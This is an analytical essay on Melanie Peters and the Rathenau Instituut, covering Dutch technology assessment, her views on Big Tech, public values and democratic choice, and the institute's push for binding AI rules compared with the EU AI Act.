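# Melanie Peters on Big Tech, European digital sovereignty and democratic values

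## Melanie Peters, the Rathenau Instituut and technology assessment

Melanie Peters (1965–2021) was a Dutch toxicologist who, from 2015 until her death on 11 August 2021, directed the Rathenau Instituut, a public institute in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society. In those years the institute wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence, Big Tech (the few very large companies, mostly American, that control widely used platforms and infrastructure), and how far Europe can decide for itself on the technology it depends on. Peters was the institute's public voice. She held that the direction of digital technology is a choice, and that citizens and parliaments should make it based on public values, the things a society wants to protect for everyone, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity.

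Peters studied food toxicology in Wageningen and took her doctorate at Imperial College in London, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies and had her on its board. She then worked as a toxicologist at the University of Texas and at Shell's research arm in Amsterdam, and later on food safety and corporate responsibility at the Dutch agriculture ministry and the national consumer association. From 2006 she ran Studium Generale, Utrecht University's platform for public lectures and debate. The Rathenau Instituut's board seems to have valued that last job most. In the institute's annual report for 2014, *Jaarverslag 2014*, the board said it hoped her experience there would help the institute organise "het goede gesprek" (the good conversation) between science and politics.

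Peters was also president of EPTA, the European network of institutions that do technology assessment for parliaments, when she died, according to EPTA's *In memoriam Melanie Peters*. Henk de Jong became interim director of the Rathenau Instituut in October 2021 and Eefje Cuppen succeeded him on 1 October 2022, so the institute's publications from autumn 2021 on appeared under other directors. The institute also founded a prize in Peters' name for people who strengthen public dialogue on science and technology, and its *Nominatieformulier Melanie Petersprijs 2026* (2026) invited nominations until 1 October 2026.

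### The institute and its legal task

The Rathenau Instituut grew out of concern about microchips. In 1978, according to the institute's *How do we determine our research themes?*, the Dutch government wanted to know whether computer automation would cause mass unemployment or open up new economic opportunities. It put the question to a committee led by Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had directed the Philips physics laboratory in Eindhoven. In the institute's *A lot can change in 35 years* (2021), Peters summarized the committee's main advice as being that society should prepare for microelectronics, that citizens should help discuss its consequences, and that someone should study those consequences systematically.

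That advice dates from 1980. Six years later, after heated arguments over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction, the education minister, Wim Deetman, founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). In 1994 the ministry rewrote NOTA's founding decree and renamed the organisation after Rathenau.

Peters worked under a later version, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009). This decree requires the institute to contribute to public debate and political judgement on issues that arise from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects. It must help both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament in particular. A second task, which dates from 2004, is to explain how the science system works. In its self-evaluation for 2017 to 2022, the Rathenau Instituut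 summarised the first task as putting social aspects on the agenda, stimulating debate and supporting political decisions. The article on tasks contains no mandate to make recommendations, which matters when interpreting the views of a director with strong opinions.

A board of at most nine people sets the Rathenau Instituut's work programme. The minister appoints the board members on the sitting board's nomination, and may comment on the programme but not veto it. Because the institute has no legal personality, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) employs its staff, including the director, and passes on the state grant. The Academy must also guarantee the independence of the institute's work. If the Academy and the institute disagree about this, the minister can appoint a mediator whose advice binds both.

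EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* put the institute's staff at about 50 and its annual budget at around 5 million euros in roughly 2012. The institute now has about 60 people and still gets most of its money from the national government, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Who we are*. Its outside commissions come mostly from ministries and other public bodies, and it accepts them only if it can publish freely.

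The external *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012–2016* (2017) found that the Academy no longer wanted responsibility for a body that does no basic research, and advised the institute to set up its own foundation. The institute is still administratively part of the Academy, and its board was discussing the relationship again in 2025, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Peters therefore had a publicly funded post with unusual independence from its funders.

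### How technology assessment works

Technology assessment is research and public debate on the social effects of a technology, meant to inform political decisions about it. The United States Congress set up the first well-known institution for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the early 1970s, and European countries began debating whether to copy it. No single method defines the field. According to *Identity shaping challenges of advising parliaments and society*, its varieties share a focus on the actual problems an issue raises, an interdisciplinary approach and a willingness to mix methods.

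The Rathenau Instituut in The Hague starts its work by choosing a subject. In its self-evaluation for 2000 to 2005, it listed three criteria: a subject must have a scientific or technological component, matter politically, socially or morally, and stimulate debate (Rathenau Instituut, 2006). Read strictly, the last criterion rules out an important technology that nobody disagrees about. By Peters' time, a programme council with members from politics, business, research and journalism advised on the choice, and the institute kept about a fifth of its capacity free for outside requests and current events.

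Next, researchers map the effects and work out which values are at stake. Which effects they count depends on which values they consider. The institute's 2017 report on digitalisation, *Opwaarderen*, covered privacy and security, but also human dignity, equality, fair relations of power and democratic control over digital infrastructure. A study limited to privacy would have had little reason to look at the size of the companies involved.

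The institute then turns to the people whom the technology will affect. With several partners, it spent three years on a national dialogue about changing the DNA of human embryos, which they took to community centres, theatres, fairs and schools. Board chair Maria Henneman reported in the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* that the Dutch were not opposed in principle, so long as strict conditions apply and the purpose is specific, such as preventing serious hereditary disease.

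Finally, the institute sets out what parliament could do. Besides full reports, it writes short "Messages to Parliament", timed to the political calendar. In 2021, when the government planned a COVID-19 pass for entry to public places, the institute used one such message to draw members' attention to the fundamental rights at issue and the need to check periodically whether the pass was still necessary. The institute produced 25 reports and 21 messages in 2020, a large output for a staff of this size.

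It is hard to establish how much of this changes policy. The Rathenau Instituut conceded in its later self-evaluation that shifts in debate and policy often cannot be traced to a particular report. It could point to some fairly direct cases, including a cabinet response that announced action on each of the five recommendations in *Opwaarderen*. It also reported a reviewer's criticism that one of its studies had relied mainly on conversations with experts, which is awkward for an institute that exists to involve more people in the debate.

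Practitioners disagree about what technology assessment should emphasise. Parliamentary technology assessment is mainly for members of parliament who will soon vote on an issue, and a good study gives them reliable facts and a fair set of options. Participatory assessment treats citizens' considered judgement as a result in its own right. Before Peters arrived, the Rathenau Instituut was already known for experimenting with participatory methods and had tried festivals, theatre, mock trials and citizen panels.

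Dutch scholars, among them Arie Rip and Johan Schot, added a "constructive" strand to technology assessment from the 1980s on. They wanted users, critics and regulators to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. They reasoned that nobody knows a technology's effects early on, and that by the time the effects are clear, investment and habit have made it hard to change. Under Peters, the institute came closest to this approach with a set of ten design requirements for a digital society with virtual reality, augmented reality and speech technology. Her colleague Mariëtte van Huijstee later presented them to German parliamentarians, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *The impact of crises marks the handover of the EPTA presidency* (2022). But the firms that build headsets and voice assistants have no duty to consider these requirements. An institute that has no part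 in the design process has to go back to parliament and ask for rules.

### EPTA and the German contrast

EPTA had 23 members by Peters' count in early 2021, and 25 a year later. The presidency rotates every year, and the organisation that holds it coordinates the network and hosts the annual conference and the council and directors' meetings. The Netherlands held it in 2021, for the first time since 2008. Peters chaired the meeting at the end of April where the directors decided on a joint publication about how different countries were handling COVID-19. Her colleagues presented it that autumn without her.

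In 2020 the Dutch parliament asked the institute how other parliaments dealt with digitalisation, and the staff drew on their EPTA contacts to answer. In February 2021 a large majority of the House of Representatives voted to set up a permanent committee on digital affairs.

EPTA members do the same job under very different arrangements. The clearest contrast with the Dutch is the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which the Bundestag founded by a contract of 29 August 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB, which EPTA (2012) describes as working exclusively for the Bundestag. According to EPTA's comparison of members, a parliamentary committee decides which studies TAB will carry out, and TAB then proposes outside experts whose reports form the core of the project. The arrangement goes back to a proposal by the Christian Democrats and the Liberals,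 who wanted an existing committee to both start studies and control them politically, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*.

The German office, TAB, studies questions that politicians have agreed to ask, while the Dutch institute mostly chooses its own and addresses the public as well as parliament. TAB's model builds trust across the parties because each group helps set the agenda, but it also makes it harder to raise a subject that a majority would rather avoid. Other EPTA members fit neither pattern. The Catalan parliament has an advisory body that commissions reports from scientific institutions, and EPTA notes that the Danish Board of Technology became a non-profit foundation in 2012, after its public predecessor was abolished. Some Germans have wanted to move a little in the Dutch direction. EPTA mentions the idea of gradually making parliamentary technology assessment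 in Germany more of a forum for public discussion.

The Netherlands handed the EPTA presidency to Germany's TAB at the Dutch embassy in Berlin on 23 March 2022. TAB's *Shaping tomorrow's digital society. Handover of the EPTA Presidency to Germany* (2022) lists the speakers, who included technology assessment rapporteurs from four party groups. The Rathenau Instituut has no such rapporteurs to report to.

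### Whose words are they?

Peters' public statements as director appear in forewords to reports, interviews and first-person articles on the institute's website, contributions to annual reports, radio appearances and talks. Some of the talks are known second-hand. Henneman, for example, gives only the gist of what Peters told the Portuguese parliament by video link about why elected representatives need scientific advice. Newspaper pieces need particular care because the institute regularly uses opinion articles, alongside briefings and messages to parliament, and bases them on its own research. Such an article under a director's name is an institutional product, even if the director wrote every line. The annual report is more clearly institutional, because the director is legally required to draft it but the board adopts it.

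Research teams write the institute's reports. The director, the chief scientist and an internal critic read each draft before publication, so Peters presumably approved the reports published while she was director, though approving a report is weaker evidence of her views than writing one. Her forewords show what she was willing to endorse under her own name, and her interviews show which parts of the institute's work she chose to emphasise and how strongly.

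Her position also made it harder for her to speak plainly. In 1999 a government-appointed committee had advised the institute to stir up discussion without taking a position itself. The 2017 evaluators praised the institute's balance but thought neutrality was harder to maintain in outside communication, where a director does most of her talking. In its next self-evaluation, the institute was still asking how far it should take sides, since some of the parties around it wanted firmer guidance than it was willing to give.

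Even her colleagues' tributes do not separate Peters's own views from her role. In the Rathenau Instituut's *In Memoriam Melanie Peters*, the board and staff wrote that to her the societal perspective meant protecting public values "such as inclusivity, justice and civil rights". The institute's 2023 self-evaluation lists the same three examples, in the same order, when describing its own aims. The institute may have taken the phrase from Peters, but she may equally have been repeating its standard wording, or her colleagues may have used that wording to describe her.

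As Peters left SOMO's board and prepared to move to the Rathenau Instituut, she told SOMO in an interview that companies should not push responsibility onto consumers, who have to choose quickly and with little information. She also said that, for victims of abuses by multinationals, she trusted complaints procedures more than the new legislation many campaigners wanted. She thought litigation favours whoever has more time and better lawyers, and that companies tend to get their way when governments regulate. Four years into her directorship, the institute was asking for binding law on artificial intelligence. She may have changed her mind, or she may have thought that a harmed community seeking redress and a technology not yet in use call for different remedies.

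## Technology as a political choice in Peters' forewords and interviews, 2017 to 2021

Peters' one-page foreword to *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading", 2017), the institute's report on digitalisation by Kool, Timmer and colleagues, already contains most of what she argued over the next four years. She began with her own diary, in which she could write whatever she liked because it had a lock. Now, she wrote, an e-reader registers which passages interest its owner, and a toy's manufacturer can listen in over the internet. She thought this was bad. Diaries had become digital and lost their lock, but she wrote that "we are not powerless", because government, business and civil society can still steer digitalisation if they take the right action.

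### What the Senate asked and what followed

Kool and colleagues were responding to a Dutch Senate motion of 23 September 2014, in which Senator Gerkens asked the government to have the institute investigate whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. They first listed the technologies they expected to matter most, including robots, algorithms, digital platforms and virtual reality. They then examined which values these technologies put under pressure and what researchers, civil society groups, regulators, ministries and parliament were doing about it.

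They found privacy fairly well protected, with tighter European rules, a regulator gaining powers and growing public attention. Equal treatment, human dignity, autonomy and the imbalance of power between companies and consumers got much less attention. One of their examples is software that predicts where the police should patrol. Officers record more offences where more of them patrol, and the software treats those records as a sign of more crime and sends officers back. Such a system can be unfair to a neighbourhood without violating anyone's privacy.

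The researchers proposed five actions. Ministries should form a joint working group and work towards a cabinet-wide vision, and regulators should get a stronger position. Companies, government and civil society should set out their responsibilities in a "digitalisation agreement". The researchers also wanted a national dialogue and regular debates in both chambers of parliament. They advised against relying on a committee, because everyone else might "park" their problems there and wait, and because their own study had already done the groundwork. The last point may well have been true, but it was awkward coming from an institute that would have had to share its field with the committee.

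The interior minister replied on 9 March 2018, also on behalf of four colleagues, in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2018). A joint reply was fitting, since Kool and colleagues had complained about poor coordination between ministries. Two years later, the House of Representatives' temporary committee on the digital future was blunter than Peters had been. *Update vereist* (Tweede Kamer, 2020) has a section headed "Digitalisering is politiek" (digitalisation is political), just before the chapter on the House's own role. The institute had been advising the committee, so the heading is weak evidence that politicians had reached this view independently.

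### Companies that know more than the state

In 2017 Peters also gave an interview to GOV magazine, published by the IT company Atos. The Dutch trade site Computable carried the interview too. She said that governments mostly regulate large data companies by fining them afterwards. She wanted to talk with Google and Facebook earlier about which public values they could help realise. She drew on her time at Shell, where, she said, the company knew more than anyone about the substances it made. In her view, this knowledge gave it a duty to inform and protect employees and others. She thought software developers were in the same position, because they can best foresee the effects of their products and lawmakers cannot write rules for an innovation that does not exist yet.

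Peters did not want companies to set the rules. Uber calls itself an app, but she considered it a transport company and expected it to accept the public values that go with transport. Airbnb says it is not a hotel, but tourism was a collective problem in Amsterdam, and only Airbnb knew how many rooms people were renting out. She thought the city was right to use its existing public-order powers. Her colleagues at the Rathenau Instituut later recalled that when she said "We have to talk to each other", she did not mean it in a noncommittal way.

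It is unclear why a company would join the conversation, let alone change its product afterwards. In September 2017 the institute invited people from all parts of society to show how to keep the digital society civilised. *Beschaafde Bits* (Hamer and Kool, 2018) collects the seventeen replies, which came mainly from public bodies, civil society organisations and academics. The police, Amnesty International and the national ombudsman contributed, but none of the large platforms did. Peters seems to have become less sure that talking works, at least in environmental policy. In 2021 she complained that inspectors who talk to companies about waste get drawn into complicated discussions of relative risk and find it hard to gain control.

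In the GOV interview, Peters praised Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven where the authorities combine video, audio and social media data to anticipate trouble. She called it a success because the cameras do not show recognisable faces. This fits badly with the right not to be monitored, which she defended in the same interview, because blurring faces protects visitors' identities but still leaves them under observation. *Opwaarderen* had also just warned against paying attention mainly to privacy.

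### Asking what a technology is for

In her foreword to *Beschaafde Bits* ("Civilised Bits"), Peters wrote that the Netherlands had for years been the most digitally literate country in the world, and that this had not happened by itself. Gerhart Rathenau had helped start a project that brought computers into people's living rooms. She thought the country should again plan ahead together, this time so that digitalisation would serve the shared ideals in its constitution and in human rights treaties. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because bringing computers into homes takes much less power than changing how a foreign company uses the data from them.

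Her other 2018 foreword is for local politicians. *Waardevol digitaliseren* (2018), by van Est, de Bakker and colleagues, responds to the association of Dutch municipalities, which had asked the institute what municipalities could do about digitalisation. Peters told the politicians to ask which question data and digital systems answer, and whether citizens are better off. She called local administrators the real innovators because, in her view, a new technology's success depends more on how it fits into society than on the technology itself.

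Van Est and colleagues compared four ways a local government can respond to digital innovation: ignore it, slow it down, promote it or transform it. They chose the last, and wrote in their summary that local administrators can neither slow digitalisation nor ignore it. Peters was more open to saying no. She told administrators to dare to look critically at digitalisation, and in 2021 she said that governments must also dare to stop when an experiment has undesirable effects.

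In her introduction to the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2019*, Peters doubted that the United States Congress had achieved much when it questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had used the data of 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The members did not know enough to question him critically. She thought the hearing had woken up politicians elsewhere, including in the Netherlands. She welcomed the Dutch cabinet's digitalisation strategy of July 2019 because questions such as who owns data come up at every ministry.

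Peters thought programmers had responsibilities too. She cited the American journalist Clive Thompson, who had spoken about his book *Coders* at the institute's annual event. Investors in social media want quick returns, so programmers have an incentive to write algorithms that show users the most spectacular posts. Peters accepted that this explained their behaviour but did not think it excused them, and wrote that whoever has knowledge must act on it. Here she applied the Shell argument to individual employees. She also wanted universities to invest in their own digital infrastructure so that they would not become dependent on large technology companies.

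"Digitalisation is not something that simply befalls us, like an unknown virus," Peters wrote in the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), and what the future holds "is largely up to us". Prime Minister Mark Rutte had said he had to take all his decisions on the virus with half the necessary knowledge. Peters replied that this had long been normal for new technology. She argued that because nobody can predict the effects, a society needs a clear idea of where it wants to go. Surveys often fail to reveal what people think about complex issues, so finding out takes real conversations.

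### The interviews of 2021

On 28 May 2021 imec, a research centre for nanoelectronics, published a joint interview with Peters and Kathleen Philips, the head of its Dutch branch. Peters wanted to talk about collective values as well as individual benefit. She said people should have the right to use a technology and the right to decline it. She used her institute's term "technological citizenship", meaning that citizens "really have a say" in which technology society needs and how to develop it. She repeated the institute's proposal for two new human rights: the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and the right to meaningful human contact.

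Philips agreed that technology should start with a discussion in society. She said that at imec this means talking to "the customer of the customer", but Peters meant something different. A kidney patient can tell imec whether an implantable artificial kidney would improve her life, and Philips was right that this matters enormously to such a patient. But customers speak for themselves, and it is no customer's job to ask who will go without the technology or what happens to people who refuse it. Peters challenged imec to ask what problem each innovation is meant to solve.

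*Data zijn het nieuwe plastic* (Peters, 2021), a July interview about the future of environmental policy, is the fullest statement of her views. She called data the new plastic because storing them costs money and energy, and because a government that never throws any away will end up with an enormous management problem. Most of her examples, though, are about who decides. In one, navigation systems could one day replace road signs with images on the windscreen. Drivers can see and check a road sign, but a digital instruction is harder to scrutinise, and without visible signs they could no longer choose to depart from the route. The Dutch railway's app already steers passengers away from busy stations. Peters thought this was in everyone's interest, but she wanted to know what would happen as such steering increased, what the intentions behind it would be, and whether anyone was supervising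 it.

Peters took an older example from a history of the Dutch economy. To make refrigerators affordable for everyone, the government needed a series of import and tax measures. Once every household had one, people bought their milk at the supermarket and the milkman disappeared. Peters used the story to show that technology, policy and ways of living have to fit together, and that such choices affect people differently. It is one of her better examples because the policy put milkmen out of work without anyone wishing them harm.

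By this time Peters was also worried about whether the Dutch government could still decide. She said that Google's smart meter takes a reading every second and the energy company's only every fifteen minutes, so large platforms already know more about households than the government does and can match supply and demand better. The state does not allow the companies that run the public energy network to make a profit, so they have less to invest in innovation, and data companies are taking over that role. In response, she wanted a national data strategy. According to Peters, Singapore already operated Australian ports remotely, and she could imagine Beijing one day running the port of Rotterdam. In 2017 she had asked what companies such as Google and Apple could do for public values, but at the end of this interview she asked whether society could gain a say over the direction in which their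 platforms steer it.

### Does the argument hold?

Peters used neither "political choice" nor "digital sovereignty" in any of these texts, so "technology is a political choice" summarises her position in someone else's words. She wrote of choices and "political weighing", and described policy as always normative. For Europe's position she used the words *autonomie* (autonomy) and *zeggenschap* (having a say). The word "sovereignty" appears in a reader's comment on Computable's page with the GOV interview. In September 2020 the institute published an article on Europe's desire for "technical sovereignty", but its publication list gives no author.

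Peters never set out the argument step by step, but it can be pieced together. The design of a technology favours some values over others, and these values conflict. In a democracy, citizens and their representatives should settle conflicts over public values, so they should also decide in what direction technology develops.

Thompson's account of social media supports the first step, since a ranking that puts the most spectacular posts first serves investors before readers. But design alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the police example, the unfairness comes partly from where officers were already patrolling, and a different police force could use the same program with different results. The argument still works with the weaker premise that design makes some outcomes much more likely than others. Society then has to make choices about use and supervision as well as design.

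There is good evidence that public values conflict. When the institute studied sensors for the police in 2019, citizens weighed safety against democratic rights and could say when they found bodycams or street cameras acceptable. Yet Peters sometimes wrote as if the important decisions had already been made. In 2017 she said that society had agreed on its values and expected innovation to stay within them, and in 2018 she pointed to the constitution. In the annual report for 2020, however, she asked which values "we cherish most" and said that finding out required talking to the public. These positions can be reconciled, because a constitution can guarantee privacy without fixing how much passenger tracking is acceptable in return for a quieter station. If the constitution settled such questions, the remaining work would mostly fall to judges and regulators. Instead, it leaves politicians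 plenty to decide, within limits that a majority cannot simply vote away.

The last premise is that these conflicts belong to democratic politics rather than to consumers or experts. Peters' Airbnb example is a good argument against leaving them to consumers, because each rental is voluntary and the city still ends up with a problem that nobody chose. Her argument against leaving them to experts came during the pandemic, when she objected that the cabinet looked to its medical advisers as if the doctor should decide, because what doctors advise may differ from what society can bear. Her case for parliaments is weaker. She said that members do not need to be experts as long as they can ask good questions, but by her own account Congress had failed with Zuckerberg because its members knew too little to do that. Parliaments therefore probably need help from bodies such as the Rathenau Instituut,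 though this conclusion also serves Peters' interests as its director.

Even if all three premises are true, they only show that citizens and parliaments *should* decide, not that they can. The Dutch parliament may hold an excellent debate about smart meters and still have little influence on what Google does with its own meters. Peters' remarks on energy data and ports suggest that she saw this problem, and it is why an argument about democracy leads to one about Europe's dependence on foreign companies.

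Much of this comes from the technology assessment tradition. The institute had been looking at effects early, involving citizens and questioning experts' authority long before Peters arrived. "Tentative governance", her term for trying things out and turning back when they go wrong, is also a response to the old problem that nobody knows a technology's effects in advance. Her own contribution was mostly a change of emphasis. Peters, a toxicologist who had worked at Shell, kept returning to the duties of people who know more than others, and she preferred to ask what a technology was for, not only what it might damage.

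### Can a publicly funded assessor be neutral?

The Rathenau Instituut measures technology against public values, which is already a position of some kind. It also depends heavily on the state, which it often studies. In 2020 the education ministry provided 4.6 million of the 5.4 million euros the institute received. The institute aims to keep outside funding below 20 per cent, and that year it was 16 per cent of the basic grant. Its programme panel included a director-general from the Interior Ministry, a Green member of the European Parliament and employees of Shell and DSM, but nobody from a large digital platform.

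The institute was still willing to be critical. The Interior Ministry was one of the two bodies that requested *Opwaarderen*, yet Kool and colleagues told it that the protection of public values fell seriously short. Their remark about the ethics committee is more worrying, because the institute had its own interest in the answer.

The Rathenau Instituut is still debating how close to politics it should be. In *Op herontdekkingstocht*, Cuppen and van Est (2026) discuss an essay by Alyt Damstra of the Scientific Council for Government Policy, a Dutch advisory body. Damstra argues that advisory councils must keep balancing involvement and distance, because otherwise politicians start treating political questions as scientific ones and science inevitably becomes political. Damstra's example is the cabinet's habit of referring to its medical advisers during the pandemic, which Peters had also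 criticised in 2021. Cuppen and van Est reply that the Rathenau Instituut is not an advisory council, although it belongs to the same system of advice.

Peters' remedy was to make the value judgements explicit. She said the institute's research showed high public trust in science, but that trust falls when governments or companies apply it. In her view, policy loses support if politicians pretend that a decision follows from a scientific test, so they should state what they weighed, who gains and who loses. Being explicit about values defends an assessor better than claiming neutrality, because readers who can see the values behind a study can disagree with them.

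Her own institute did not always meet this standard either. In the foreword to *Opwaarderen*, the values at stake are privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity. In *Beschaafde Bits*, Peters began with good work, safety and human dignity, and in the annual report for 2019 she named transparency, privacy and solidarity. Van Est and colleagues also counted efficiency as a public value. Different subjects may call for different lists, but Peters did not explain how she chose them, or what should happen when efficiency and solidarity conflict.

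## Artificial intelligence, European values and the demand for binding law

The institute's researchers used a more consistent list of values than Peters did. *Opwaarderen* had grouped the problems of digitalisation under seven headings: privacy, autonomy, security, control over technology, human dignity, justice and power relationships. De Jong, Kool and van Est (2019), in *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values*, applied the same list to artificial intelligence shortly before a national digital conference that March. They concluded that ethics codes had clarified the goals and that it was time for shared rules and legislation. In May the institute made the same demand to parliament. Peters was director at the time, but neither text is in her name.

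### AI as a system that makes decisions

De Jong and colleagues preferred the term "AI systems", which they described as automated decision systems that observe their surroundings, analyse what they observe, act, and may learn from the result. This broad description covers software that follows "if this, then that" instructions as well as software that learns from data. They also treated AI as inseparable from the sensors, platforms and databases around it.

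This wording helps because people already know to ask whether a regulator or the person affected can check a decision, how far a human was involved, and who is responsible. De Jong and colleagues also asked whether a doctor who ignores the system's recommendation will soon have to explain why. If so, the doctor would still formally make the decision, but following the system would be safer for her.

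They borrowed three more questions from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who studies the business models of technology companies: who has the knowledge, who decides who has it, and who decides who gets to make that decision. The third question is the most political, because without legislation the answer is usually the company that built the system.

They were concerned about rights, discrimination and control over decisions, not about people losing control of highly capable AI. They thought AI beyond human intelligence was "a long way off", and pointed out that AlphaGo, Google's champion Go program, could not suddenly play a different game. They used "control over technology" to mean insight into algorithms, responsibility and predictability.

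### From job application to rejection

De Jong and colleagues briefly give the example of a recruitment system that Amazon had to suspend because it ranked women's applications at the bottom. The case involves most of the values on their list. The institute usually divides the use of data into collection, analysis and application. In a 2017 talk, *Putting human values at the heart of the digital transition*, van Est proposed separate principles of fairness for each.

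An employer that wants such a system first collects old applications and records of whom it hired. The main value at stake here is privacy. People send in a CV to get a job, so using it to train software is a new purpose. The institute lists this as "goal displacement".

The software then looks for patterns in the records that distinguish the people who got jobs. More men than women work in IT, so the software can learn to treat signs that an applicant is a man as signs of a good candidate. Nobody intended Amazon's system to do this. This puts equal treatment at risk. It also puts control over technology at risk, because the people who run the system may not know which patterns it uses.

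Finally, the software ranks new applicants and a recruiter reads from the top. A well-qualified woman near the bottom gets no interview and is unlikely to find out why. This is again a matter of equal treatment. It is also a matter of human dignity, because the software rates her by other people's careers, and of power, because the employer can investigate the ranking and she cannot. Hiring from the top of the list also adds more men to the records used to train the next version.

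Privacy law helps mostly with the first step. In *The search for a good digital life*, van Est writes that Dutch politicians have dealt with privacy since the 1970s. The older privacy principles cover matters such as stating a purpose, limiting collection and obtaining consent. Following all of them does not prevent discrimination, as with the predictive policing software described in *Opwaarderen*.

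### Values-driven innovation

De Jong and colleagues summed up the Chinese approach as AI for administrative purposes and the American one as AI driven by the private sector. China's July 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and they wrote that AI there helps to assess and modify citizens' behaviour. The Trump administration gave companies wide scope and wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The European Commission also wanted more industrial capacity and better preparation for changes in the labour market, but De Jong and colleagues thought its third aim, an "appropriate ethical and legal framework", set Europe apart.

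The contrast relies heavily on government strategies, which are partly advertising, and it flatters Europe a little. They put Amazon's 2017 spending on research and development at 22.6 billion dollars and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 16.6 billion, and noted that large technology companies often spend more than entire countries. A legal framework can bind such companies when they operate in Europe, but it does not give Europe comparable companies of its own.

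De Jong and colleagues called their practical proposal for Europe "values-driven innovation". It means starting from public values and developing the business model, the law and the social setting along with the technology. They wanted ethics to be part of innovation programmes from the start, whereas the Dutch government had left constitutional rights and ethics to the final section of its 2018 digitalisation strategy. They praised the United Kingdom for drawing up cybersecurity standards for self-driving cars early enough for manufacturers to build on them. Dutch regulators could do something similar by attaching conditions on privacy or transparency to temporary permits.

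Their best example is Eindhoven and Amsterdam, where sensors in the streets raised the question of who controls the data and how to prevent a monopoly. The two cities called for national ground rules and drew up a code of their own, which the association of Dutch municipalities adopted. Local governments can use it to demand, for instance, that systems from different suppliers work together. But a city has this leverage because it manages the streets where the sensors hang, and it has no similar leverage over a search engine.

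### Why ethics codes were not enough

By 2019 there were many ethics codes for AI. Google and Telefónica had published principles, an American conference had produced 23 principles, and a European expert group was finishing its guidelines. De Jong and colleagues found that the codes overlapped a good deal and shared a core of values from human rights treaties, but often left out unequal power. That omission is unsurprising in codes that powerful companies wrote for themselves.

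De Jong and colleagues also objected that several organisations usually work on one AI system, so it is unclear whose code applies when the codes differ. They added that a code is neither enforceable nor the product of a democratic process. They recognised that data protection and other laws already applied to AI, but complained that platforms had dismissed existing law as obsolete to avoid their responsibilities. The European Court of Justice had to rule that Uber offers a transport service, which left member states free to set the conditions for it.

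The Rathenau Instituut's May 2019 message to parliament, *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* ("Shortage of democratic control over digitalisation"), turned this into four points for Dutch politicians. The first was to be careful with open government data. Google Maps uses public transport and traffic data for free, which improves its service and strengthens a position that the institute already considered a de facto monopoly. The second was to supplement ethics codes with democratically made law.

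The institute also wanted stronger supervisors, with enough money and powers. They needed to cooperate too, because four Dutch authorities were involved in enforcing a single European directive on payment services, and online disinformation touched on five areas of law.

The last point was technological citizenship, which the institute divided into the skills to benefit from digital technology, the knowledge and resilience to deal with its risks, and the ability to take part in debate and political decisions about it. One suggestion was a body or fund that would guide people in managing their personal data and compensate them when someone misuses it.

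### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor of science and technology studies, had raised a more basic objection to ethics at an institute event on 9 November 2017, where Peters gave the welcome. One of her lecture slides (Jasanoff, 2017, in *Transactional Times*) explains why "even ethics" is not enough. She argued that ethics "privatizes questions of value" because it puts individual values such as bodily integrity ahead of collective concerns such as inequality. For example, a company can satisfy its ethics code by asking every user for consent while becoming ever more powerful. She added that ethics turns public values into a matter for experts, that the law often does not require it, and that it tends to favour research and development even when the research is questionable.

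The institute's 2019 position directly answers the point about law. It also partly answers the point about collective values, since de Jong and colleagues criticised the codes for neglecting power. On expertise, the institute was right to want citizens to take part in decisions. But the message to parliament gives no procedure for this, and only suggests that members check whether new policy sufficiently involves or represents citizens.

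The position is weakest as an answer to the presumption in favour of research. Values-driven innovation is about how to innovate well, and the article's three suggestions all assume that innovation will go ahead. The institute had a better answer in the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, which van Est had proposed at the 2017 event, but the article's suggestions do not include it.

Jasanoff did not think regulation was enough either. She argued that it assumes more knowledge and managerial capacity than states usually have, and that it often comes too late and focuses on products because it is tied to the market. By her standards, binding law and stronger supervision would be only part of an answer.

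### What the AI Act adopted and left out

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most other regulators had issued guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The institute had asked for binding rules, but this does not prove that it influenced the EU, since the Commission's own expert group was already working with much the same values in 2018.

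The Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. It bans some uses, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, and places heavier duties on "high-risk" ones. In *AI Act*, its overview of the law, the European Commission gives reasons very similar to those of de Jong and colleagues. It says that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, so people may not be able to tell whether a hiring decision was unfair.

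Software that ranks job candidates is high-risk under the AI Act, even when its rankings go to human caseworkers, according to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help desk for the law. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports the same approach for recruiters who formally take the final decision. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, an applicant can ask an employer what role such a system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. This right applies if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's first proposal had no individual rights of this kind, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

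The AI Act's protection has gaps. Public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other users must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* sets out, but an ordinary private employer need not. The Act also does little about unequal market power, which the EU addressed mainly in the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's article on AI literacy covers staff and others who operate AI systems for an organisation, which is much narrower than technological citizenship.

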